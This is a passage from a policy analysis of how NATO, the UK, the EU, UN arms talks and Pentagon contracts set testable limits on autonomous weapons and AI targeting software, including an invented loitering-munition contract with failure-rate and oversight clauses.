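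Security accreditation concerns whether a system is safe to connect to a classified network, not how accurately it identifies a target. NATO reported extensive testing over the previous year, but the functions it named from the 2026 exercise were automated scripting and the responses of the opposing forces, both of which help staff run an exercise.

Neither NCIA's announcement of the purchase nor the later announcement of full capability mentions the six principles or gives a limit on autonomy. They also don't state whether anyone completed the self-assessment or the risk assessment that NATO's own policy calls for. The contract, the requirements or classified procedures may well contain limits. Janes reported that Vice Admiral Morley, a senior NATO officer, has spoken of using AI to support decisions under clear constraints, but neither announcement specifies any.

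The system's design leaves many of these choices to NATO. It can work with any AI model, and by mid-2026 the models in use included ones from Mistral and Meta. Users can also build their own applications on it, and they deployed more than 50 during 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026). In *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), published by the military communications association AFCEA, David said he expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of 2026. He also said his team was working to connect a multinational "sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. An assessment that NATO made at the time of purchase could not have covered applications that users built later.

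How much the software does by itself also depends on its configuration. Based on conversations with Palantir staff, Janes (2026) reported that parts of the company's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead said a person remains involved and the system can adapt to what the military requires. NATO may not have configured its version this way, but the product has no fixed limit on autonomy, so the buyer has to specify one.

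One limit that NATO officials have described publicly applies to images that countries supply. In AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, said that a country can supply an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. He said NATO staff can attach that condition to the image's metadata, which stops the image from appearing in the targeting workflow. Enforcing the use limit in software makes it something close to a capability ceiling, and a tester could check it by tagging an image and searching for it. However, it restricts only what data people may use and doesn't limit how far the system may act without them.

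David also said that NATO controls all revisions and updates and runs the software on its own servers, which partly addresses the problem of suppliers changing a product after testing. In October 2026 Palantir's Louis Mosley said that neither his company nor the US government could switch the system off, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a summary of press reports. If both men are right, NATO is mainly responsible for keeping the system within its limits.

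### The UK directive and the EU funding condition

Two European instruments go further than NATO's principles. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The directive part of a JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is mandatory for the ministry and the armed forces. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, which overlap heavily with NATO's.

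JSP 936 differs mainly in that it assigns duties to particular people. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer accountable for the responsible use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior decision-makers. An auditor could check whether the organisation has appointed the officer and whether the team did the assessment. But these are still process limits, and the directive sets no maximum level of autonomy. Like Directive 3000.09, it applies to a supplier through the contract.

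The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU instead sets a funding condition in Regulation 2021/697, which created the European Defence Fund. The fund has a budget of about €8 billion for research and development from 2021 to 2027. It cannot fund lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when carrying out strikes against humans.

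This comes closer to a capability ceiling than anything in NATO's principles, because it concerns what the weapon's design makes possible. It also applies before anyone builds the weapon. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment, and the European Commission screens proposals before signing a funding agreement.

The condition still has several gaps:

- It has an exception for early warning systems and for countermeasures with a defensive purpose.
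- It covers only strikes against humans. A weapon that hunts radars by itself would seem to remain eligible, and it is less clear how the Commission should treat one that hunts crewed tanks.
- It requires only the possibility of control. A drone with both a supervised and a fully autonomous mode might qualify, because an operator could choose the supervised one.
- The regulation does not define "meaningful human control".

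A refusal also stops only the EU's contribution. A member state can still develop or buy the same weapon with its own money.

The EU repeated the condition in its 2023 regulations on ammunition production (ASAP) and joint procurement (EDIRPA), and the Commission included it in its 2024 proposal for the European Defence Industry Programme. EDIRPA matters most to buyers because it supports purchases, whereas the European Defence Fund pays for research and development.

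### Why NATO's principles stay broad

The best argument for broad principles is that 32 countries with different laws and equipment can share them. France, for example, has developed its own AI-supported command system, Arcadia, in response to Maven. Allies that use different products can still ask their suppliers the same questions about reliability or shutdown. Van Weel hoped that common standards among what were then 30 members would shape what industry builds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also warned against regulating so tightly that allies could not defend themselves, for example against AI-driven drone swarms, which he thought only AI could counter.

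The principles carry no penalty for members that ignore them, and a government can claim to follow all six without changing a contract. A common vocabulary also helps a buyer little if each country defines "appropriate" for itself. The certification standard was supposed to narrow those differences.

Different national laws seem to be only part of the explanation. EU members also differ in their laws and military policies, and most belong to NATO, yet they agreed on a binding condition about a particular kind of weapon. Agreement was probably easier because the condition restricts only what they fund together, so each country can still buy what it wants on its own.

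## What does a legal review of a new weapon check?

A weapons review is a state's legal check on whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. A treaty requires most states to do this check, so unlike NATO's principles or Directive 3000.09, the requirement does not depend on a defence ministry's own policy. The review is still a process limit, because reviewers apply existing law and no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so a highly autonomous weapon can pass. But reviewers can also approve a weapon for some uses only, and those conditions can limit how a military uses it.

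### The duty under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The state must do this when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. An army that designs its own loitering munition should therefore bring in lawyers when it studies the idea and again as it develops the design. An army that buys a finished one abroad has to review it before the purchase.

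In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published the standard handbook, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*. According to the guide, a state buying a weapon cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another state's review. One reason is that the two states may have joined different treaties.

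More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China and nearly all NATO members, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not. The Protocol binds states, not manufacturers. It lets each state decide who does the review and how, and it does not require anyone to publish the result.

### Why the United States reviews weapons anyway

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon began requiring legal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and still requires them under its own directives on acquisition and the law of war. The United States must still follow the treaties it has joined and the customary rules on weapons, and a review can reveal a violation before the Pentagon has spent the money.

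Under the department's *Law of War Manual*, reviewers mainly check whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. Parties to the Protocol apply similar tests. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, lawyers conduct the legal review in two stages, one for each round of approval.

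US officials treat reviews as good practice, not as a duty that customary law imposes on every state. They defended this position at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session, records the US delegation asking to delete "must" from a paragraph on legal reviews, so that it would refer only to obligations each state already had. A future administration could narrow the US review policy without violating Article 36, although the underlying bans would still apply.

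### The review, step by step

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a loitering munition that finds armoured vehicles by itself. Under the ICRC's method, reviewers start by considering the weapon together with its normal or expected use, because the same munition may be lawful against tanks in a desert and unlawful in a crowded town. They collect a technical description and performance figures, and ask which targets and terrain the army has in mind. They do not have to consider every possible misuse, since any rifle can be used against civilians.

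Reviewers then look for specific bans. Treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, and many states have also given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. If the munition scattered small bomblets, a British reviewer would probably have to reject it, because the United Kingdom has joined the convention on cluster munitions. An American reviewer would not have to reject it on that ground.

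Reviewers next check whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by comparing the injuries it causes with the military advantage of using it. This test mostly concerns the warhead, so autonomy changes little. An explosive charge injures a tank's crew in the same way whether a person or a program picked the tank.

The most important test for autonomy is whether a weapon is indiscriminate. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a common example of the first kind, because its crews could aim it at a city but not at a factory. The loitering munition has a small warhead, so its blast is easy to limit, but an army's ability to direct it at a specific military objective depends largely on how well its software recognises one.

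Under the guide, reviewers also consider damage to the natural environment, as well as the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience", an old formula for cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether that formula alone can make a weapon unlawful.

### What autonomy changes

The law on attacks places duties on people. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide upon an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and call off the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

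The reviewer of an ordinary guided missile can mostly leave these judgements to the crew, but needs to know that the missile hits what they aim at. When software picks the target, it does part of the verification, so the reviewer has to decide whether a commander can rely on it. That decision requires test data broken down by target and surroundings.

Suppose trials show that the munition mistakes one bus in 500 for a troop carrier in open desert, and one in 20 in a town. The law sets no permitted error rate. The reviewer might conclude that a commander could lawfully use the munition in the desert but not in the town. The reviewer would also want to know how many buses the testers used, and whether any were partly hidden or painted green.

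Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder to leave to software, because the advantage depends on the commander's plan. A commander can weigh the two before launch, but that judgement holds only while the facts stay roughly the same. A refugee column has little time to arrive during a ten-minute search of one square kilometre, but a two-day search of a whole province makes the earlier judgement almost worthless. Reviewers therefore have a legal reason to examine the same limits on time and area as Directive 3000.09.

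At the September talks, delegations disagreed about how much a state must know in advance. The United States and Israel wanted to delete a provision about systems being reliable, predictable and traceable. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for learning systems, and Pakistan agreed but wanted to keep the concept with a qualifier. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with the law if it could not predict a system's effects. This is a good objection to deleting predictability altogether, because a reviewer who cannot estimate the effects has no basis for saying that forces can limit them.

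### Approval with conditions

The desert munition shows why many reviews would end in approval with conditions. Reviewers can approve it on condition that forces use it only outside built-up areas and for no more than 30 minutes at a time. Mexico's delegate to the United Nations talks similarly described reviews as a way to identify in advance the conditions that make a weapon compatible with the law.

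A condition like this starts in a lawyer's document, and someone has to put it where it will affect the weapon. The project office could add it to the specification by requiring a timer and a map of forbidden areas that operators cannot override, which would make it a capability ceiling. The military could also write it into the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use force, as the ICRC's guide recommends for restrictions on use. That would make it a use limit. Not every military uses the term "rules of engagement". Russia's delegation told the September session that its forces have none and put such matters in other documents.

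Article 36 does not require the state to put the condition in the contract. The office that manages the purchase may also know little about the condition, because governments often treat a review as confidential legal advice. If the lawyers finish the review after the ministry has signed the contract, the supplier can charge extra for the timer or refuse to add it, and the army may settle for a warning in the manual.

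This is a reason to start the review early. A notice on the UN's meetings site for an event run by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes procurement as the phase at which buyers conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact (UNODA, 2026). But with no finished weapon to test, an early review relies on designs and promises. A careful reviewer would give a provisional answer and list the evidence the supplier has to produce before a final one. The contract would then need to give the government the right to that evidence.

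### Does targeting software need a review?

Article 36 applies to a "weapon, means or method of warfare" but does not define these terms. A drone with a warhead is plainly a weapon, but it is less clear whether the duty to review covers targeting software such as NATO's version of Maven, which does not fire anything.

In *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues for a broad reading under which states should review tools that are integral to military decisions, even if the tools are not weapons themselves. If a program wrongly marks a clinic as a command post and a busy officer accepts the recommendation, the result can be the same as if a drone's own software had made the error.

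Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argued for a narrower reading in a 2019 article on cyber operations. In their view, computer code is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare because it does not directly inflict the harm, although an operation that uses it can be a method of warfare. The same reasoning would exclude a program that only produces a list of targets, though they were not writing about targeting software. A state might still have to review how its forces use the list.

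*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) examines what lawyers can learn from reviews of cyber weapons about which AI tools deserve scrutiny.

In September 2026 the states taking part in the UN talks agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that may send data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Sari thinks the looser wording could include sensors and software that merely may feed into an autonomous attack, and that these could then need a review under Article 36. He adds that it is unclear whether states intended this. The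 chair of the talks said the change made no substantive difference.

Even on Sari's reading, the description would not settle whether ordinary targeting software needs a legal review. It covers systems that can attack without intervention by their operator, so a program that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves each strike, would seem to fall outside it. The description also does not define the terms of Article 36. For now, a ministry can order a review of its targeting software as a matter of policy, or cite the narrow reading if it does not want one.

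### Reviews by the buyer, behind closed doors

The most serious criticism of weapons reviews is that the lawyers who do them usually work for the same ministry that wants the weapon. They seldom publish their conclusions, and no international body checks their work. More than 170 states have a duty to review new weapons, but scholars generally put the number known to have a regular procedure at around 20 or fewer. Some others may review weapons without announcing it.

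Australia is among the states that put the most weight on legal reviews. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes its commitment to review all new means and methods of warfare, so that forces operate weapons within acceptable "systems of control". Australia had explained the idea of systems of control to the UN talks in 2019. A legal review is one of several layers, along with design, testing, training, orders for the particular operation and an evaluation afterwards, so a tester or commander may still catch a fault that the reviewer misses.

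This reply has some force, because many of the dangers of an autonomous weapon come from where and how it is used, which a lawyer in the capital cannot foresee in detail. A commander's order about a particular valley can be more precise than any rule written years earlier. Australia has also tried to improve reviews elsewhere. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists an Australian paper on expert meetings about reviewing autonomous weapons. It also lists draft articles on prohibitions and other measures, based on existing law, that Australia submitted with Canada, Japan and others.

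But these layers are not fully independent, because one government runs them all. Pressure to field a weapon quickly can weaken the tests, the review and the training together. The reply also does not apply to the many states with no known review procedure.

A legal review checks only whether a weapon breaks existing rules, and some states think those rules permit too much. In 1988 a US Army legal review concluded that using lasers as anti-personnel weapons would be lawful. The reviewers may have read the law of the time correctly, but in 1995 states agreed on a treaty protocol that banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

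### What the UN talks proposed

The blinding-laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than ten years. Their Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a text.

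Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went further towards concrete limits than Article 36 does. It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also said that states should:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself
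- make sure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate a system in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep a system within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

A buyer could turn most of these into specifications. But the draft gave no figures, so each state would still have chosen its own maximum duration and area.

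The draft also had a clause on procurement, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for training and countermeasures. The chair removed it on 3 September 2026. He told the United Nations meeting that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Germany, Austria, Ireland and others regretted this, and Germany said the issue had to be part of future negotiations.

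Legal reviews were also contentious. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct them in addition to meeting their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, objected that reviews are already a legal duty under Article 36 and wanted the whole section to become the basis for binding rules. By September the wording was "must", but only in accordance with each state's obligations. Turkey still objected to a phrase taken from Article 36, the United States would not accept a clause on reviewing modified weapons, and Russia called that clause redundant, though Brazil considered the paragraph absolutely central.

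The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report still included legal reviews, but Turkey stated for the United Nations record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Under that interpretation, states outside the Protocol took on no new duty.

The group's description of an autonomous weapon may be more useful to a buyer. The chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered and rejected wording based on what the system was designed to do. Unlike the definitions in Directive 3000.09, it therefore does not take users' intentions into account. A drone with a fully autonomous mode would count as autonomous regardless of the instructions in its manual.

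### The November 2026 review conference

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September. Austria said there that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the outstanding issues. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted each state to decide the forms of human control.

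The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group received a mandate to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law already covers the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

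In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. That limit would exclude a house or bridge that becomes a target because of how an enemy uses it. If a state accepted these rules as binding, its reviewers could check a weapon against a specific prohibition near the start of a review. A weapon that autonomously targeted individual soldiers would fail that check, whatever its error rate. Under existing law, reviewers have to decide whether such a weapon's software and planned conditions of use are good enough.

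## How can a limit be written so that it can be tested?

A condition from a weapons review binds a supplier only once it is in the contract. Testers can check it only if it describes something they can observe and makes clear which result counts as a failure.

In an invented example, an army wants to buy a loitering munition that may strike only vehicles an operator has selected, inside a 10-by-10-kilometre area and within 30 minutes of launch. The army's contracting office could write that limit in at least three ways.

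### Three drafts of one limit

The office could borrow a principle from Directive 3000.09 and write in the contract, "Operators shall be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The seller could deliver a munition with a video screen and an abort button and argue that these satisfy the clause. It could also argue that a munition that picks its own targets satisfies the clause, since a commander would still have judged when and where to launch it. The army could refuse either product, but the dispute would be over what "appropriate" means. After delivery, the army could also reduce the operator's role and still claim to be following the clause.

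The office could instead restrict use: "The army shall use the munition only against vehicles that an operator has selected, inside a 10 by 10 kilometre area and within 30 minutes of launch." This wording is specific, but it binds only the army, so the seller could still deliver a munition that flies for two hours and can attack anything. The army could break the limit by issuing a new order, and the seller could object only if it found out. Such wording suits a supplier that wants to restrict its customer, as some AI companies do in contracts for general-purpose models.

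A performance specification can set a capability ceiling by requiring the limit in the product itself: "The munition shall be unable to strike anything except a vehicle that an operator has selected, inside the area and within 30 minutes of launch." The seller has to build this limit into the munition, and the army can refuse delivery if a trial shows that the limit doesn't work. The drawback for the army is that its own crews could not extend the 30 minutes in an emergency.

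### The performance specification, part by part

That sentence still doesn't give enough detail to run a trial. A fuller version needs eight parts. The figures in the drafts below are also invented.

> **Behaviour.** The munition shall detonate only on a vehicle its operator has selected, inside the area the operator has specified, and within 30 minutes of launch. Otherwise it shall make its warhead safe and land at a recovery point.

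The contract needs to define "selected", for example as the operator marking one vehicle on the screen and the munition recording the choice. The vehicle may then drive behind a barn, and a similar one may come out. The contract could require the munition to prompt the operator again whenever it loses sight of the vehicle for more than three seconds, and to make its warhead safe if the operator does not respond.

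The timer alone will not keep the munition inside the area, because at 100 kilometres an hour it covers 50 kilometres in half an hour, five times the area's width. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition may calculate that it is inside the area when it has already left. The contract could require the munition to make its warhead safe once its possible position error exceeds 200 metres. During trials, the army should use its own tracking equipment to measure the munition's position.

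> **Operating envelope.** These limits apply by day and night, in open country and villages, in winds up to 40 kilometres an hour, against trucks and armoured vehicles, and with the radio link or satellite navigation jammed.

A seller will prefer a narrow envelope because the seller promises nothing about performance outside it. A wide envelope requires the army to run more trials. The contract should also cover how the munition behaves at the edge of the envelope, for example by requiring that it cannot be launched in fog.

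Copying official definitions into a contract can cause trouble. The Department of Defense directive's definition of "failure" includes human error, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. That breadth helps officials weigh a weapon's total risk, but a seller cannot price every trick a future enemy might invent. The parties could list the decoys and jammers to be used in the trial and leave the remaining risk with the army.

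> **Failure rate.** No more than one flight in 1,000 shall end in a strike on anything the operator did not select, with 95 per cent confidence. The munition shall hit at least 80 per cent of selected vehicles.

The confidence level means that a munition with a failure rate worse than one in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the trial. The army needs more trials to verify a lower rate. The permitted rate should also reflect the size of the purchase. If the army buys 4,000 munitions and uses them all, a rate of one in 1,000 allows about four wrong strikes. The contract needs the second sentence because a munition that never attacked anything would meet the first.

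> **Evidence.** The seller shall hand over the video, logs and settings from every trial flight, including flights that it stopped early.

Unless every test flight counts, a seller could repeat the flights that failed and report only the successes. The army and the seller should agree beforehand on the few reasons for discounting a flight, such as a broken camera on the test range. The army can also gather evidence before it commits much money. Maven officials told GAO that they gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

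> **Software version.** The results apply only to software version 4.2 and the settings recorded at the trial.

A version number can easily be reused after a model changes, so the contract can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's parameters changes the hash. The settings matter too. Recognition software typically gives each object a score and treats the object as a target if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 leaves the model's file and its hash unchanged, but the munition will accept many more doubtful targets.

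> **Notice of changes.** The seller shall describe any change to the software, settings or sensors 30 days in advance, and shall not install it until the army agrees in writing.

Sensors belong on the list because a new camera can change the images the model was trained to recognise. The notice gives the army time to decide whether the old test results are still valid.

> **Test access and data rights.** For as long as the munition is in service, the army and the testers it chooses may run and examine the software, and may share the results with other government buyers.

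Buyers easily overlook data rights. Emergency-management officials told GAO that they could not share their damage-assessment model's outputs with other federal and state agencies because they had not obtained the rights when they awarded the contract. Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data rights for lawyers, program staff and contracting staff, and still wanted more training on the clauses afterwards.

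> **Breach.** If the munition fails the trial, the army may reject the batch, and the seller shall correct the fault and repeat the trial at its own cost. If the fault appears after delivery, the army may ground the munitions and recover 20 per cent of the price.

The parties also have to distinguish a breach by the seller from one by the army. If a unit disables the timer and a munition then strikes a truck after 50 minutes, the seller has not broken its promise. A tamper-proof log would help show who disabled the timer.

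### Words that resist measurement

Limits that concern the quality of a person's decision are much harder to specify. Two testers can watch the same recording, agree on every event in it, and still disagree about whether the operator's role was "appropriate", because the recording doesn't contain the standard for judging that. Testing for "meaningful" control requires finding out whether the operator understood enough for the decision to make a real difference. A rule against doing something "intentionally" makes a breach depend on a state of mind, so a unit that repeatedly hit the wrong vehicles through carelessness might not break it.

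The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also depends on what commanders and operators meant to target, but a trial can only compare the strike with the target recorded as selected. If an operator clicks on the wrong truck and the munition hits it, the munition passes the trial, although nobody intended to hit that truck.

Under the directive, the Department of Defense gives particular officials the job of turning its AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements". It also makes minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy a research priority. A contracting office that cannot wait for the results can use measurable substitutes, though each one leaves something out:

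| Measure | Example of a requirement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | The operator has at least 10 seconds between seeing the target and the last chance to abort | Whether the operator spends the time looking, or is watching five other munitions |
| Information shown | The screen shows the target, the age of the picture and the state of the radio link | Whether the operator notices and understands it |
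| Rate of overrides | Testers record how often operators reject the software's proposals | Whether the operators reject the right ones |
| Planted errors | Operators catch at least nine in ten wrong targets that testers insert | How they behave when tired, under fire and not expecting a test |

A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that operators have stopped checking it. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. Operators who reject exactly those 20 have an override rate of 2 per cent, but so do operators who reject 20 correct targets and approve all the wrong ones. Planted errors help testers see whether operators are checking, because the testers know the right answer.

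Combining the measures helps, but a munition could still meet every requirement in the table while its operators exercised poor judgement. A buyer who sets a minimum of 10 seconds should have a reason to think that is enough, such as trials in which operators made many more mistakes with less time.

### What drone solicitations asked for in 2026

Recent US solicitations for autonomous drones contain many numbers, but few of them concern human control. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion on cheap one-way attack drones through its Drone Dominance program. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the invitation for the program's second phase, projects orders for 60,000 drones. To enter the qualifying event, a drone must have a wireless command link and a practice warhead with a device that shows whether it is armed or safe. The entry rules do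 not require an operator to select each target.

The Pentagon says it is particularly interested in some optional features, including automatic target recognition and "onboard logic that enables the drone to continue its mission" after the link is cut. It does not specify whether the drone may then attack only a target the operator has already chosen or may look for another. The Pentagon could settle this by adding one sentence. The distinction matters especially for the program's close-quarters drones, whose targets are mainly people, because a drone that selected people by itself would need senior review.

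The 18-page invitation never mentions Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon still has to follow the directive, and other documents may cover its requirements. For the third phase, which closed in October 2026, the program's application page (NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*) lists a software safety program for armed drones and a guide to the safety data that vendors must supply.

The commercial terms in the second-phase invitation are much stricter. A company that delivers more than five months after the order loses 20 per cent of the payment. On the smallest order of long-range drones, 4,000 at $4,500 each, that would be $3.6 million, excluding warheads. A company can lose the whole payment if its drones contain parts from prohibited countries. Strike accuracy affects a company's ranking and therefore the size of its order, but the invitation neither caps the rate of strikes on the wrong target nor cuts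 payment for them.

Two other terms would make a limit harder to test. S2MARTS encourages vendors to improve their drones between the qualifying event and the final one, so results from the first event may describe older software. The government receives only limited rights to technical data. It can share the data with certain support contractors, but an independent university laboratory would generally need the vendor's permission to receive it.

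The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs Swarm Forge, a project on groups of at least four drones working together. Its *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) calls for swarms "under meaningful human command" that can complete entire missions autonomously, including finding and attacking a target. It also calls for them to work in a "non-deterministic manner", so the same situation can produce different behaviour. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how a swarm will behave on the next mission.

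DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) quotes more of the solicitation, in which officials seek "minimal operator intervention" and "in-field learning" that can adjust confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission. A buyer could cap intervention at, say, two commands per drone per hour, but "meaningful human command" has no comparable measure. If the thresholds change in flight, the swarm may no longer have the settings that testers examined. CDAO's public overview does not mention the directive either.

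The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, is more explicit about operators in *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)*, a contest for uncrewed boats that launch armed drones. Operators must be able to keep "positive control" of boats and drones throughout the mission, and drones should engage targets "under operator command". DIU requires a range of 200 nautical miles and a cruising speed of 10 knots, but gives no figure for positive control, such as the longest permitted loss of contact. It also wants a fail-safe way to abort an attack, which it says is to avoid unexploded munitions. The solicitation doesn't mention Directive 3000.09.

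DIU came closer to a testable rule in a $100 million contest for Orchestrator, software that turns spoken or typed orders into commands for groups of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a requirement to show operators realistic information about communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". A tester could cut the radio link and time how long the screen takes to show the loss. The article also reports Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group backs the contest, as saying that the human must always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. Testers could check that only by questioning operators during a mission, and they would have to decide which answers were good enough.

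Sellers can set limits at this stage too. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, OpenAI limited its role in a bid for the Pentagon's drone software contest to translating voice commands into digital instructions. That role excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. An engineer could check part of this limit by examining which messages the translation software can send and which systems receive them. Software that stays within the limit could still send drones to the wrong place if it gets a grid reference wrong.

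### Guidance for contract writers

Contracting staff have had little official help with such clauses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and that the armed services had none of their own. By May 2025, the department had issued an AI adoption strategy and drafted a decision aid, and GAO considered its recommendation to the department partially addressed. Its recommendations to the Army, Navy and Air Force were still open, partly because the services were waiting for the department.

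In its April 2026 audit, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. None of the four systematically collected lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require it. Officials said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would have liked a set of vetted contract terms. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that it require staff to record such lessons, including useful clauses, and submit them to a shared government collection.

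IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2025, is for organisations, particularly public bodies, that buy AI or automated decision systems. It covers defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors and their products, writing the contract and monitoring the system afterwards. Its main contribution is to connect these stages, so that a risk the buyer identifies at the start can become a question for bidders and then a contract term. In the munition example, an army worried about the weapon misidentifying vehicles would ask bidders for error rates and then put a maximum rate in the contract. The standard is not specific to weapons, and the army would still have to choose the rate itself.

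### The case against tight specifications

Precise clauses can quickly go out of date. An army might specify trials against the jammers and vehicles it knows about in January, but the enemy might change both by June. If every adjustment needs a contract amendment, troops may have to keep using outdated software. Precise terms may also deter suppliers. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they prefer flexible contracts, with repeated rounds of development, to fixed requirements.

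Another objection is that buyers will favour limits that are easy to measure when they write a specification. A tester with a clock can check whether the munition stopped after 30 minutes, so that limit will get a number and a test. Recognising that a vehicle's crew is trying to surrender may matter more, but a trial of it is much harder to stage and score. Sellers will also tend to design for the test. If every trial uses green trucks on open ground, a product can pass without being much use in a village. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, so a buyer cannot simply adopt an existing one.

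A buyer can meet the first objection by being strict about the limit and flexible about the design. The invented contract does not prescribe a camera, a model or a programming language. The army can also keep the terms most likely to change, such as the list of jammers, in a schedule that both sides update every six months. Drone Dominance already handles supply chains this way. According to S2MARTS, its rules on where parts come from get stricter with each phase, and companies must meet them while they continue to improve their drones. It seems feasible to treat a failure rate similarly, although testing a rate costs more than checking a parts list.

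The objection about measurement is harder to answer. A buyer can vary the trials and keep some of them secret, as the Pentagon does by not telling Drone Dominance vendors the full scenarios in advance. It can also keep the general principle in the contract alongside the numbers, so that officials have grounds to reject a munition that passes every trial but behaves in a dangerous way nobody anticipated. They would again have to argue about what "appropriate" means, but they would have trial results as evidence. Officials facing a delivery deadline may still find it easier to accept a munition that has met all its numbers than to reject it under the general principle.

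## What do Pentagon contracts with AI companies say about limits?

In the invented munition contract, the buyer wanted the limit. With general-purpose models, AI companies have usually been the ones asking for limits on military use, and since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried to keep such limits out of its contracts. The published part of OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It bans using them to direct autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control.

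### The any-lawful-use clause

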